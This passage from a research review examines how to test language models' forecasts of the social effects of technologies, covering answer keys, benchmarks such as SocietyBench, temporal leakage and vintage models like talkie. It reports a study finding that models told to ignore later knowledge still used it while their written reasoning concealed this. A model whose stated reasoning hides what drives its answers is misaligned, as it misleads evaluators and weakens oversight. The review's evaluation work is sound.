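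The estimate depends on the planned routes being unrelated to local growth, which they seem to have been. The planners of 1947 mainly wanted to connect distant cities and serve national defence, and the number of highways they planned for a city was not clearly related to its recent growth. Across the 139 metropolitan areas in the study, each highway planned out of a city centre led to about half a highway being built, on average.

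Highways explain only about a third of the change in city populations relative to their metropolitan areas. Other researchers have pointed to crime, white families' racial preferences and the desegregation of city schools. A forecaster who said in 1950 that highways would empty the cities would have been partly right, as would one who named school desegregation.

The study also covers just one link. It is about highways, not cars, and it doesn't test whether the new suburbs then brought the retail park. Most downstream effects have no equivalent of the 1947 plan and no study this careful. A key should therefore grade the evidence for each effect, using labels such as well measured, broadly accepted by historians, or disputed. Readers should be told if a model's score falls sharply when the disputed effects are excluded.

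Drawing the key only from strong causal studies would be cleaner. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) does this for policies, taking all its cases from peer-reviewed research in economics and social science. One advantage is that such studies include results few people would guess, and the paper finds that models systematically fail on the counter-intuitive cases. The disadvantage is that economists study what they can count, so the key would have a lot about wages and house prices and very little about friendship, manners or religion.

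The people writing the answer key also know what the technology went on to change. Without a checklist, they will list the effects that became famous, which appear often in models' training data. To reduce this bias, they could go through all 21 of Ogburn's areas of life and record what the technology changed in each, including "nothing much" where that is the answer. Two teams could do this separately, and the overlap between their keys would show how far a score depends on who wrote the key. If the teams agree on only half of the effects, a difference of a few points between two models would not show that one forecasts better than the other.

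### Effects that never came

If a test includes only effects that happened, a forecaster who says yes to every proposed effect can score as well as one with good judgement. Testers also need plausible effects that didn't happen.

Failed technologies are one good source of false effects. The family aeroplane, the videophone of the 1960s and the passenger airship all had serious backers. Almost nothing belongs in the answer key for these, so a model that confidently lists twenty social transformations should score close to zero. Another source is predictions about successful technologies that never came true, such as the claim that the telephone would defeat crime. Both are better than false effects that a tester makes up today, because somebody at the time found them believable.

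Elon University has a database of predictions about the internet from 1990 to 1995. Many of them broadly agree with a later forecast that by 2014 the internet would widen people's social networks and so increase trust in society. To use this forecast as a control, testers would have to show that the internet didn't have this effect, which takes the same causal work as showing that an effect is real. Knowing whether trust went up isn't enough, just as the rise in births after 1946 doesn't settle whether Ogburn was right.

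Asking for probabilities makes the penalty for a wrong prediction fairer, because the penalty grows with the forecaster's confidence. Under a Brier score, a model that gave a 10 percent chance to the defeat of crime, which didn't happen, is penalized only 0.01, while one that gave it 90 percent is penalized 0.81. A forecaster can therefore include an unlikely effect at little risk. Testers can also compare a model's average probability for effects that happened with its average for those that didn't. If these are 60 and 55 percent, the model barely distinguishes between them, even if each prediction sounds sensible.

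Merton's self-defeating predictions need separate treatment. *What we got wrong*, from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), reviews developments that analysts expected but that never happened. One of its six explanations is a change in policy, which it calls "perhaps the best way to be wrong." The National Academies go further and argue that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions, whether or not it was accurate. That standard is reasonable for judging a single warning to a minister, but it doesn't help much in choosing between models, because someone would have to work out what the minister would have done without the warning. For a backtest, it is enough to exclude cases where records show that people acted on the prediction.

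### A rubric for plausible chains

One existing test scores effects by their order. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 21 prompts, two of which ask for a chain of consequences. In one, volcanic ash dims the sun over a valley of plants, rabbits and foxes. In the other, a government puts a 50 percent tariff on imported microchips, and the model has to trace the effects over two years.

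Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, graded the answers. It gave one point each for the correct first-order effect, at least one plausible second-order effect, and at least one plausible third-order or "systemic" effect. For the tariff, an answer could get all three points by saying that chips will cost manufacturers more, electronics will become more expensive, and other countries will start a trade dispute.

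This measures only plausibility, because the tariff is imaginary and there is no outcome to check. One model could predict a net gain in jobs and another a net loss, and both could get full marks. One plausible effect of each order is enough for full marks, even if the model also lists twenty silly ones.

The prompts also contain much of the answer. The tariff prompt directs the model first to the companies that use chips, then to consumer prices, other countries' responses, and jobs. The valley prompt states that the rabbits eat the plants and the foxes eat the rabbits. The large models' high and often perfect scores are therefore not very surprising. Claude Opus 4.1 also graded its own answers, since it was one of the 18 models.

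Pei and colleagues wanted a profile of how models reason, and never presented this as a forecasting test. The rubric could still be useful in a backtest to check whether each step in a chain follows from the one before. A model that can't connect the steps is unlikely to foresee much. But a perfect score only means that the model can tell a coherent story, as Ogburn did about aircraft and the birth rate, and a coherent story can still be wrong.

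### SocietyBench

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) checks forecasts against real outcomes. It uses five news stories: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American law forcing the sale of TikTok, the threat to remove the computer maker Super Micro from the Nasdaq, and President Trump's tariffs. Software turned news reports and social media posts about each story into a dated timeline that separates events from public opinion.

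The software then disguised each timeline by replacing every name and moving all the dates by the same amount, up to 180 days either way. Three other models tried to identify the story, and it went into the test only if none of them could confidently name the specific event. Restoring the real names and dates raised scores on the probability questions by only one point on average. That suggests memory didn't help much, although the gain would also be small if the models being tested had recognised the disguised stories.

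Each story has 25 cutoff dates. At each one, a model sees the timeline up to that point and answers two kinds of questions about what comes next. For the first kind, it gives the probability that an event will happen within a certain window. There are about 25,000 of these questions in English and about 25,000 in Chinese, and roughly half describe events that didn't happen. For the second kind, the model gives the date of an event that did happen. Only events within 90 days of the cutoff count.

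Both parts are scored from 0 to 100, and an uninformed guesser gets about 50. GPT-5.5 came first with 75.0 overall, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 70.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 66.3. Three Chinese models scored between 63 and 64. On the probability questions, two simple rules based on how often similar events had happened so far scored about 54, and all six models easily beat them. One of the models did slightly worse when it was given agent software, including a program that simulates a crowd of social media users.

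The probability score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards overconfidence. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect 58 points for forecasting 70 percent, but 70 points for forecasting 100 percent. Wang and colleagues rescored the answers with the Brier score and the order of the models held up, so the ranking is probably fine. But the probability score shouldn't be taken as a measure of calibration, even though the paper calls it that.

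The models scored higher on events that never happened than on events that did, averaging 76.1 and 60.3 respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, with 84.3 on false events and 46.4 on true ones, while GPT-5.5 was almost even at 78.3 and 73.5. With equal numbers of true and false events, GPT-5.5 is about ten points ahead. If nine events in ten were false, Opus would lead by almost three. A backtest with many failed technologies could therefore favour the model most inclined to predict that things won't happen, whether or not it is better at anticipating social effects.

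The models were best at rejecting events that the testers had made up from scratch, which is another reason to take controls from real predictions. They did worst when asked whether something would happen within 7 days, 14 days and so on up to 90. Wang and colleagues think the models too readily predicted that whatever was in the news would continue.

This test bears somewhat on second- and third-order effects, since the tariff story must include a good deal of reaction and counter-reaction. But the questions cover whatever happens next, and the scores don't separate events caused by earlier ones from the rest. The horizon is also very short, and the scoring gives less weight to later events. An event 90 days after the cutoff date counts for about a fifth as much as one on that date, and by the same formula, an event ten years out would count for less than 1 percent as much. No people took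 the test, so we can't tell whether a score of 75 is good.

### The closest comparison with people

No published test appears to score both current models and human panels on the dated downstream effects of past technologies. This may be partly because forecasting researchers prefer questions that are easy to score. In their survey of the field, Xu and colleagues exclude narrative answers with no scorable forecast, which make up most of what a model writes when asked what a technology will lead to.

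The closest thing to such a test is one task in *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of fact-checking on the Chinese social media platform Weibo. The task covers five changes to the rules for notes that users attach to misleading posts. One change, for example, started paying people for approved notes. Models and 12 human forecasters read about each change, along with earlier data, and predicted whether four measures of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same. They made separate predictions for the first two weeks and for days 29 to 90, for a total of 40 questions.

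The answer key deals with causation better than most. Fan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data from before each rule change and projected it forward to estimate what would have happened under the old rules. They counted activity as up or down only if it differed from that projection by more than 20 percent. They caution that this doesn't prove the rule change caused the difference, since something else could have happened in the same weeks.

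GPT-6 Astra got 67 percent right and the people averaged 50 percent. The other three models ranged from 39 to 53 percent. The questions tested second-order effects, because users were changing their behaviour in response to a new rule. But all 40 questions come from five rule changes, so one or two of those changes could account for much of Astra's lead over the people, which was about seven questions. When the models' predictions guided a simulation of daily activity on the platform, the results barely correlated with what happened (−0.10 to 0.16).

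Most forecasters also did worse on the later period, even though it ended after only three months. GPT-6 Astra fell from 70 to 63 percent, the people from 51 to 49, and the weakest model, Qwen3.6, from 53 to 25.

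## Can a model be tested on history it already knows?

Testing a model on how the car changed society may measure what the model remembers instead of how well it forecasts. Researchers call it temporal leakage when information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that such information can get in through training data, search results or the choice of questions.

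### How later information gets in

Testers often try to keep the answers out of the training data by asking only about events after a model's stated knowledge cutoff. But developers publish that date to tell users when answers may be out of date, and it doesn't guarantee that the model was trained on nothing later. OpenAI gave one version of GPT-4o a cutoff of October 2023, and at first the model's answers showed no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. That could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Developers may also add more recent material after the main training, such as users' ratings of answers, or put recent news in the hidden instructions that come with each chat. It is safest to assume that a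 model may have information about anything that happened before its release.

A model with no information about later events can still find it through a search engine. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned results about American politics, although the date only became famous after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, returned results about the city's Institute of Virology. Some of these pages may have been old, but a present-day search engine ranks old pages by what people came to care about later.

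Web pages found through date-filtered searches often contain the answer. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected about 100 pages from Google for each of 393 forecasting questions with known answers, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that day, and for 41 percent, a page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81 and 55 percent.

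One page about missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners kept updating it until 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information except a sidebar that linked to news from December 2023. Another page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by what it omits. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war, it shows that there was no war by 2024.

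El Lahib and colleagues measured how much leaked information matters by having a model forecast 93 questions from 2025. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, no better than with no pages at all and barely better than always answering 50 percent. With leaky pages, its score improved to 0.108. A tester who trusted the date filter would have concluded that the model was an excellent forecaster.

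Filtering the results again helps, but even a low leak rate matters when a forecaster reads many results. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a stricter filter, after which 1.37 percent of 10,000 sampled results still stated later facts. If a forecaster reads 50 such results for a question, and leaks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks is about 50 percent. Filters also make the task too easy by discarding articles that were later updated. The original version of such an article may have pointed to the wrong outcome, and a forecaster at the time would have had to cope with it.

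The choice of questions can leak the answer without any document. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know yet that it was no. Someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that she didn't, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one well-known test had this flaw, and at least 10 percent in another.

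Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because newspapers rarely report what didn't happen. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Simple classifiers got more than 80 percent of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right by using such shortcuts. Similarly, asking for the social effects of an obscure machine from 1908 suggests that it had some.

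### Hindsight in people

People have a similar problem when they already know how an event turned out. The classic experiments are in psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted in 2003. Students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four outcomes. Some also read a final sentence stating how the event ended. Fischhoff told different groups different endings, most of them false.

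Students who had not been told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34 percent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who had read an outcome rated it as more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated that sentence much more relevant than did students who believed the Gurkas had won.

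In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They overestimated how much they would have foreseen. This well-known finding has a mixed replication record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication repeated this second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect.

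### Telling a model to forget

Testers have given language models much the same instruction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether nine models could follow it, using 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 were settled before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, so all nine could have read the answers. The other 276 were settled after the latest cutoff, so none could have. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date before any of the questions was settled. If the models could obey, they should have scored about the same on both sets.

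The models scored much better on the older set. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap between the two sets overall. It closed 91 percent of the gap for questions about business, but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events, such as elections, are harder for a model to set aside.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering hardly changed this. The three models trained specifically to reason did better than the other six on questions that none of them could have seen, but they also had larger gaps (0.086 against 0.064 in Brier score, and 0.097 against 0.067 when they wrote out their reasoning). Yet their reasoning avoided any mention of later events 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 98.2 percent for the others.

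Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check for leakage. Sometimes the leakage is visible. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the new member's accession, and gave a probability of 100 percent. Other answers contain no such evidence. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, a Gemini model reasoned from past wars to a starting point of 10 to 20 percent, then answered 4 percent. There was no ceasefire, but the reasoning doesn't show whether the model reached 4 percent through good judgement or by partly recalling the outcome.

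Li and colleagues think that training a model both to answer correctly and to appear obedient in its reasoning teaches it to justify what it already knows. A simpler explanation is that the stronger models remember more. The study included only three of these models, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

The best evidence that the older questions were not just easier comes from a comparison of two models on the same questions, all settled in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, from a Chinese developer, was trained on data up to about the end of that year, which could have included the answers. The training data for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ended in September 2024, before any of the questions were settled.

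| Brier score (lower is better) | Questions from late 2024 | Questions neither model could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.136 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.204 | 0.21 |

The best explanation for DeepSeek-V3.2's lead over GPT-5.1 on the late-2024 questions is that it had read about those months. The questions don't seem to have been easier, because GPT-5.1 scored about the same on them as on the others. Human forecasters also found the study's older and newer questions about equally hard, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243. DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't seem to be the better forecaster either, because it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on the questions that neither could have seen.

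DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't need to recall the answers to gain from this. It may have had information about the situation in November but not about what happened in December. A real forecaster in November could use that information, but a model told to use nothing after January 2023 should not, so in a backtest it counts as leakage, just as recalled answers would.

### Can testers block the leak or subtract it?

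Better instructions help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff in a sentence, recall a relevant fact with its date, and then answer. On the hardest questions, where a later event affects the answer only indirectly, GPT-4o was right 50.5 percent of the time with a plain instruction and 66.4 percent with the two added steps. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning it was right only 25.1 percent of the time, perhaps because it had more chances to bring up later facts. The two added steps also improved two other models' scores, from 39.0 to 58.6 percent and from 61.6 to 70.2 percent.

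The same paper includes a test with 900 historical events. When the pretended date is earlier than an event, the model has to answer that the event has not happened. Llama 3.3 succeeded 72.0 percent of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5 percent with both recall steps. But a model can pass by comparing the pretended date with the event's actual date, which it is supposed not to know. The test shows that a model can imitate someone from the past, but Li and colleagues found that models that do this well can still forecast with knowledge they shouldn't have.

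Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measure leakage by splitting a model's explanation into single claims and searching for the date each became public. They then rerun the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each claim moved the forecast. The leakage score is the share of the total influence that comes from claims that became public after the forecast's cutoff date. If four claims have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only the heaviest became public after the cutoff, the score is 40 percent.

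Their full system throws out the late claims, searches for replacements, and makes the final forecast only from claims that pass. On 1,942 older questions, it cut the leakage score by 83 to 89 percent compared with date-filtered search alone. For one model, Qwen3.5-35B, the score fell from 13.1 to 1.8 percent. Accuracy dropped by 1.5 points or less. (The other 827 of the study's 2,769 questions came from after the models' cutoffs and served as a check on the method.)

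The drop in score was larger where the past gave little warning. In one task, the model had to rank five stocks by their returns over the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, as if it were forecasting on 1 December 2019. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.5, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.724 with date-filtered search, but 73 percent of the influence on its ranking came from leaked claims. With the full system, it scored 0.613. Zhang and colleagues regard this as what an honest analyst could have achieved at the time, but 12 percent of the influence still came from leaked claims, so the score without any leakage could be lower.

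Checking claims also can't catch a model that uses hindsight to choose among true, properly dated facts. A model that knows about suburbs could explain its forecast for the car by citing the price of farmland near Detroit in 1908 and the houses people were already building along tram lines, and every claim would pass. Fischhoff's students did something similar when knowing the ending changed which facts seemed relevant to them.

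Instead of blocking the leak, testers could measure how much it improves a model's score and subtract that. Comparing scores before and after the model's cutoff doesn't isolate this effect, because models also know more about the months close to their cutoff and so forecast those better. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proves that scores alone can't separate the two effects, however many questions the tester adds. In the paper, the comparison wrongly indicated leakage in four of five leading models, on questions that had all been settled after their cutoffs, when they couldn't have seen any answers.

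Zhang and Stadie therefore bring in outside information. One method looks for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since without a leak the model's knowledge should fade gradually. The other compares the model with a similar one that could not have seen the answers. They tested both methods on two models they had trained on the same documents, except that one model's copies stated the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions. One such document per question improved the score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The jump method detected the planted leak at the right date and found no leak in the other model.

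In models in actual use, the forecasting tests detected leakage once, in GPT-5.5, whose error jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. The other models showed no significant leakage at the dates tested, but the method would have missed a jump smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model.

The most useful part for slow social effects is a formula for where leakage does the most damage. It treats the leaked forecast as a blend of the honest forecast and the true outcome:

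leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is 0 if the model uses no leaked information and 1 if it only recalls the answer. The leak reduces the Brier score by w(2 − w) times the honest score. Suppose an honest forecast gives 20 percent to an event that happened, for a score of 0.64. If w is 0.5, the leaked forecast is 60 percent and the score falls to 0.16, which is three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

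If the forecast without leakage was already 90 percent, its score was 0.01, and leakage could barely improve it. Leakage therefore helps most with outcomes that were surprising at the time and that people wrote about a lot afterwards. In the planted test, the improvement was 13 times larger for the hardest fifth of the questions than for the easiest fifth, although the formula predicted an even larger improvement for the hardest fifth.

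### Vintage models

The cleanest solution is to test a model that has never read about the outcome. Vintage models are language models trained only on text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one whose training text stops at the end of 1930. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

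TypewriterLM, the model in *A Language Model from 1913*, is smaller, and its training text ends earlier. Nearly all of that text comes from books in Harvard's library. There are several others, including Ranke-4B, a set of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes another, a Polish model whose training text ends before 1918.

One way to test such a model is to measure how well it predicts the text of descriptions of later events. The usual measure is bits per byte, which is 0 for text that the model predicts perfectly and rises as the text becomes less predictable. Levine and colleagues measured this for nearly 5,000 events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". Bits per byte rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

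The TypewriterLM team built a similar test from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. They also questioned the models about 1,744 of these events to test the models' knowledge of the past and check for leaked information about later events.

| | talkie | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Training text ends | 1930 | 1913 |
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Tokens of training text | 260 billion | 54 billion |
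| Surprise at events before the cutoff (bits per byte) | 1.138 | 1.235 |
| Surprise at events after the cutoff | 1.605 | 1.604 |
| Earlier events recalled, with the right year | 34.5% | 6.2% |
| Later events recalled, with the right year | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Later events for which it gave any correct detail | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The surprise figures are for the basic models and the recall figures are for versions that can answer questions.

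Surprise is a crude measure of forecasting ability. A sentence about Sputnik would score as surprising even for a model that had predicted satellites, because English readers in 1930 didn't know the word "Sputnik". A bland sentence about an election could score as predictable even for a model that couldn't predict the winner. The levelling off of surprise after the 1960s therefore doesn't show that talkie could forecast the 1990s as accurately as the 1960s.

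Its answers in plain English are easier to judge. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks ...* reports that talkie predicted a Europe of 2026 with a billion inhabitants and iron railroads across the continent. Steamships would take ten days between London and New York, and people would spend the winter in Paris and the summer in London. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so ten days is a poor extrapolation even from the newspapers of the time. It reads more like a forecast from several decades earlier, perhaps because so much of the training text was written well before 1930.

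When prompted about a second world war, talkie predicted that one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." The same answer listed possible flashpoints, including China and Japan, and included a warning that a spark could come at any moment. Because it covers both war and peace, the answer can't be wrong, so it only looks partly successful in light of Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. The predictions that the telephone would help both the police and criminals have the same flaw.

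### How much later text slipped in?

The training data for these models certainly includes some text from after their cutoff dates, but nobody knows how much. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in because library records sometimes give the wrong date for a modern document, and because old books can contain modern introductions or footnotes.

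This makes talkie's answer about the war harder to interpret. The model rated the war unlikely even though its training text contained some facts about it, so leaked information doesn't always show up in a model's answers. A wrong forecast therefore doesn't prove that a vintage model's training text is free of leaks.

The TypewriterLM team traced two leaks to likely sources. The model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely sources were a series of reports on American mineral resources that began in 1882 and the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The library had dated some later volumes by the year their series started, so the filter did not remove them.

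The very low leak rates in the table are weak evidence that little leaked. TypewriterLM fully recalled only 6.2 percent of the events it should have learned from its training text, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too. A larger model trained on the same text might show many more leaks.

A vintage model can also pick up modern habits when developers train it to hold a conversation. The talkie team used one of Anthropic's Claude models to rate answers during this training, and the smaller version of talkie ended up writing in the numbered lists common on the web. The TypewriterLM team avoided this by limiting answers to words from an old source passage, plus a few basic words like "the" and "this". This matters for a test that asks for lists of consequences, because a vintage model's idea of a good list may come from the present.

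### Weak foresight or just weak models?

So far, we can learn little from the failures of vintage models about whether language models can foresee social change. A forecaster has to know the present to predict the future, and talkie could fully recall only about a third of the events before its cutoff. In Underwood and colleagues' tests of knowledge about past periods, it scored 22.6, while the modern Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. On a test of everyday common sense, it scored about the same as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

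Poor text is part of the reason. Software has to convert every page from before 1931 from an image into text, and it makes many mistakes with old print. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70 percent. They also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on standard tests, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference.

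Larger dated models trained on more text should do better. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a series of models with text cutoffs at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. Their largest averaged 58.1 percent on seven reasoning tests, compared with 48.9 percent for an earlier, smaller model of the same kind and 66.1 percent for LLaMA-7B, which had no date limit. They conclude that dated models are weaker mostly because of their limited scale.

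That is encouraging for models that stop in 2013, since the web has plenty of text from before then. It is less encouraging for models that stop in 1913, because nobody can write more text from that period. The talkie team estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a large improvement, but still far less capable than the models policymakers consult now.

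Some of the failure would probably remain even with a perfect vintage model, since nobody in 1930 could have known much about 2026. Testers could find out how much comes from model size by giving talkie's modern twin questions about events after its own training data end, and giving talkie matching questions about the early 1930s. If the twin did just as badly, the likelier cause would be the small size of both models, and if it did much better, the old text. Testers could also give the same questions to vintage models of several sizes. If larger models kept getting better at predicting the 1930s but not the 1960s, that would be some evidence of a real limit on foresight.

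### Why the car is the worst case

According to Zhang and Stadie's formula, leakage does the most damage when an outcome was hard to foresee but has been widely written about since, as with the car's effects on cities. Suppose a careful forecaster in 1908 would have given retail parks a 5 percent probability, for a Brier score of 0.90. A modern model that gives the known outcome a weight (w) of 0.9 would say about 90 percent and score 0.01. For an obscure machine with an equally surprising effect, w might be only 0.1, and the model would say 14.5 percent and score 0.73. The model would look much better at forecasting the car's effects, though without leakage its forecast would be 5 percent in both cases.

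The remedies also work worst here. If models have trouble ignoring a well-reported election, the history of the car must be far harder to ignore, because it is spread across novels, films, planning textbooks and arguments about parking rather than contained in one fact. Disguising the names, as SocietyBench did with its news stories, wouldn't help much, since any useful description of the car would identify it. Date filters wouldn't help much either. In El Lahib and colleagues' study, 46 percent of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27 percent for 2025, and nearly every web page about the cars of 1908 was written decades later.

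Subtracting the leak isn't possible either. There is no jump to look for at the cutoff, because the car's effects on twentieth-century cities all came long before any modern model's cutoff. The comparison method needs a model of similar ability that wasn't trained on text about those effects. Only a vintage model could meet the second requirement, but vintage models are very weak, and Zhang and Stadie warn that a weak comparison model makes the leak look larger than it is. Even talkie's training text covers too much, since people were already writing about traffic jams and suburbs by 1930.

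This is another reason to prefer technologies like the milking machine. Some leakage remains, but results on business questions in Li and colleagues' study suggest that models can set aside obscure facts more easily than famous ones. A backtest on the car can still expose a bad model. If a model trained on a century of writing about suburbs leaves them out of its forecast, it is unlikely to do better with a technology that nobody has written about yet.

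## How good are the lists of consequences that models write?

People usually give high ratings to the consequences that language models list. An item gets a high rating if it sounds possible, fits the technology or gives the reader a new idea. None of this is evidence that the effect will occur, and most of the researchers who collected these ratings did not check whether the effects occurred.

### Almost everything sounds plausible

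*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) compared four models that are now several generations old. The study began with 17,590 news articles that mentioned harms from AI. GPT-3.5 turned each article into a neutral description of the technology and a summary of the harms. The four models then read 514 of these descriptions and wrote one harm for each. The prompt for GPT-4 asked for "a single negative impact of this technology" in one sentence.

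GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them to follow requests as a chatbot does. Allaham and Diakopoulos fine-tuned the other two, GPT-3 and the basic version of Mistral-7B, by training them further on about 32,000 pairs of descriptions and harms from the news.

Raters, whom the paper doesn't identify, judged whether each harm was clear, detailed, relevant and plausible. They judged plausibility by how reasonable it was to conclude that the harm could happen. They called 99.4 percent of GPT-4's harms "very plausible", compared with 91.3 percent for the fine-tuned GPT-3, which scored lowest. They called none of the 1,934 harms they rated "not plausible". They rated one model's suggestion that someone might misuse Neuralink's brain implants for mind control "somewhat plausible".

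If every item passes, the test can't separate effects that will happen from effects that won't. For example, the mistaken prediction that the telephone would defeat crime would probably have passed.

The raters were less satisfied with the level of detail, and thought that 79 percent of GPT-4's sentences could explain more. In one example, the fine-tuned GPT-3 went from AI that manipulates voters to a loss of trust in democracy without describing how the first leads to the second. Those missing steps are what a reader most needs to check in a forecast of downstream effects. The lack of detail is partly due to the format, since the instruction-tuned models had a limit of 25 tokens, or roughly twenty words.

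### What the lists leave out

Allaham and Diakopoulos also sorted the harms into ten categories, which they had derived from the news reports. Six of them show the main differences:

| Share of all harms | News reports | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts, such as disinformation | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
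| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Governance of AI | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Safety of autonomous systems | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The instruction-tuned models wrote about jobs and money far more often than journalists did. Each missed two of the ten categories, while the fine-tuned models covered all ten.

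These gaps are probably less serious than they look. Each model could name only one harm per technology, so a missing category may have been its second choice. For driverless cars, both instruction-tuned models wrote that drivers would lose their jobs, while the fine-tuned Mistral-7B wrote that the cars might be less cautious than people and cause more accidents. GPT-4 would very likely have mentioned accidents in a list of five. The job losses it named are also a second-order effect, while crashes are first-order. Some of the "governance" harms, such as the "need for a global regulatory framework for AI", are recommendations rather than harms, so a model that leaves them out has arguably followed the instructions better.

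News reports are also an imperfect standard for judging these lists. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) point out in *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* that researchers worry about alienation and loss of agency, but that these harms were missing from the news sample and therefore from the fine-tuned models' answers. A model can match news coverage perfectly and still miss the harms that the coverage omits. Neither study compared the harms the models listed with later events.

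GPT-4 failed to write about some kinds of harm even when prompted for them. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos asked it for short scenarios about how generative AI might harm the news and its readers. They used a list of 50 specific harms, grouped under ten themes, from scenarios that people had written. When the prompt gave only the theme of well-being, nine out of ten stories involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. Naming each specific harm in the prompt worked better, but GPT-4 still portrayed only 39 of the 50. When asked for physical harm, it wrote about anxiety and paranoia. It never produced an adequate story about discrimination, perhaps because of its safety training.

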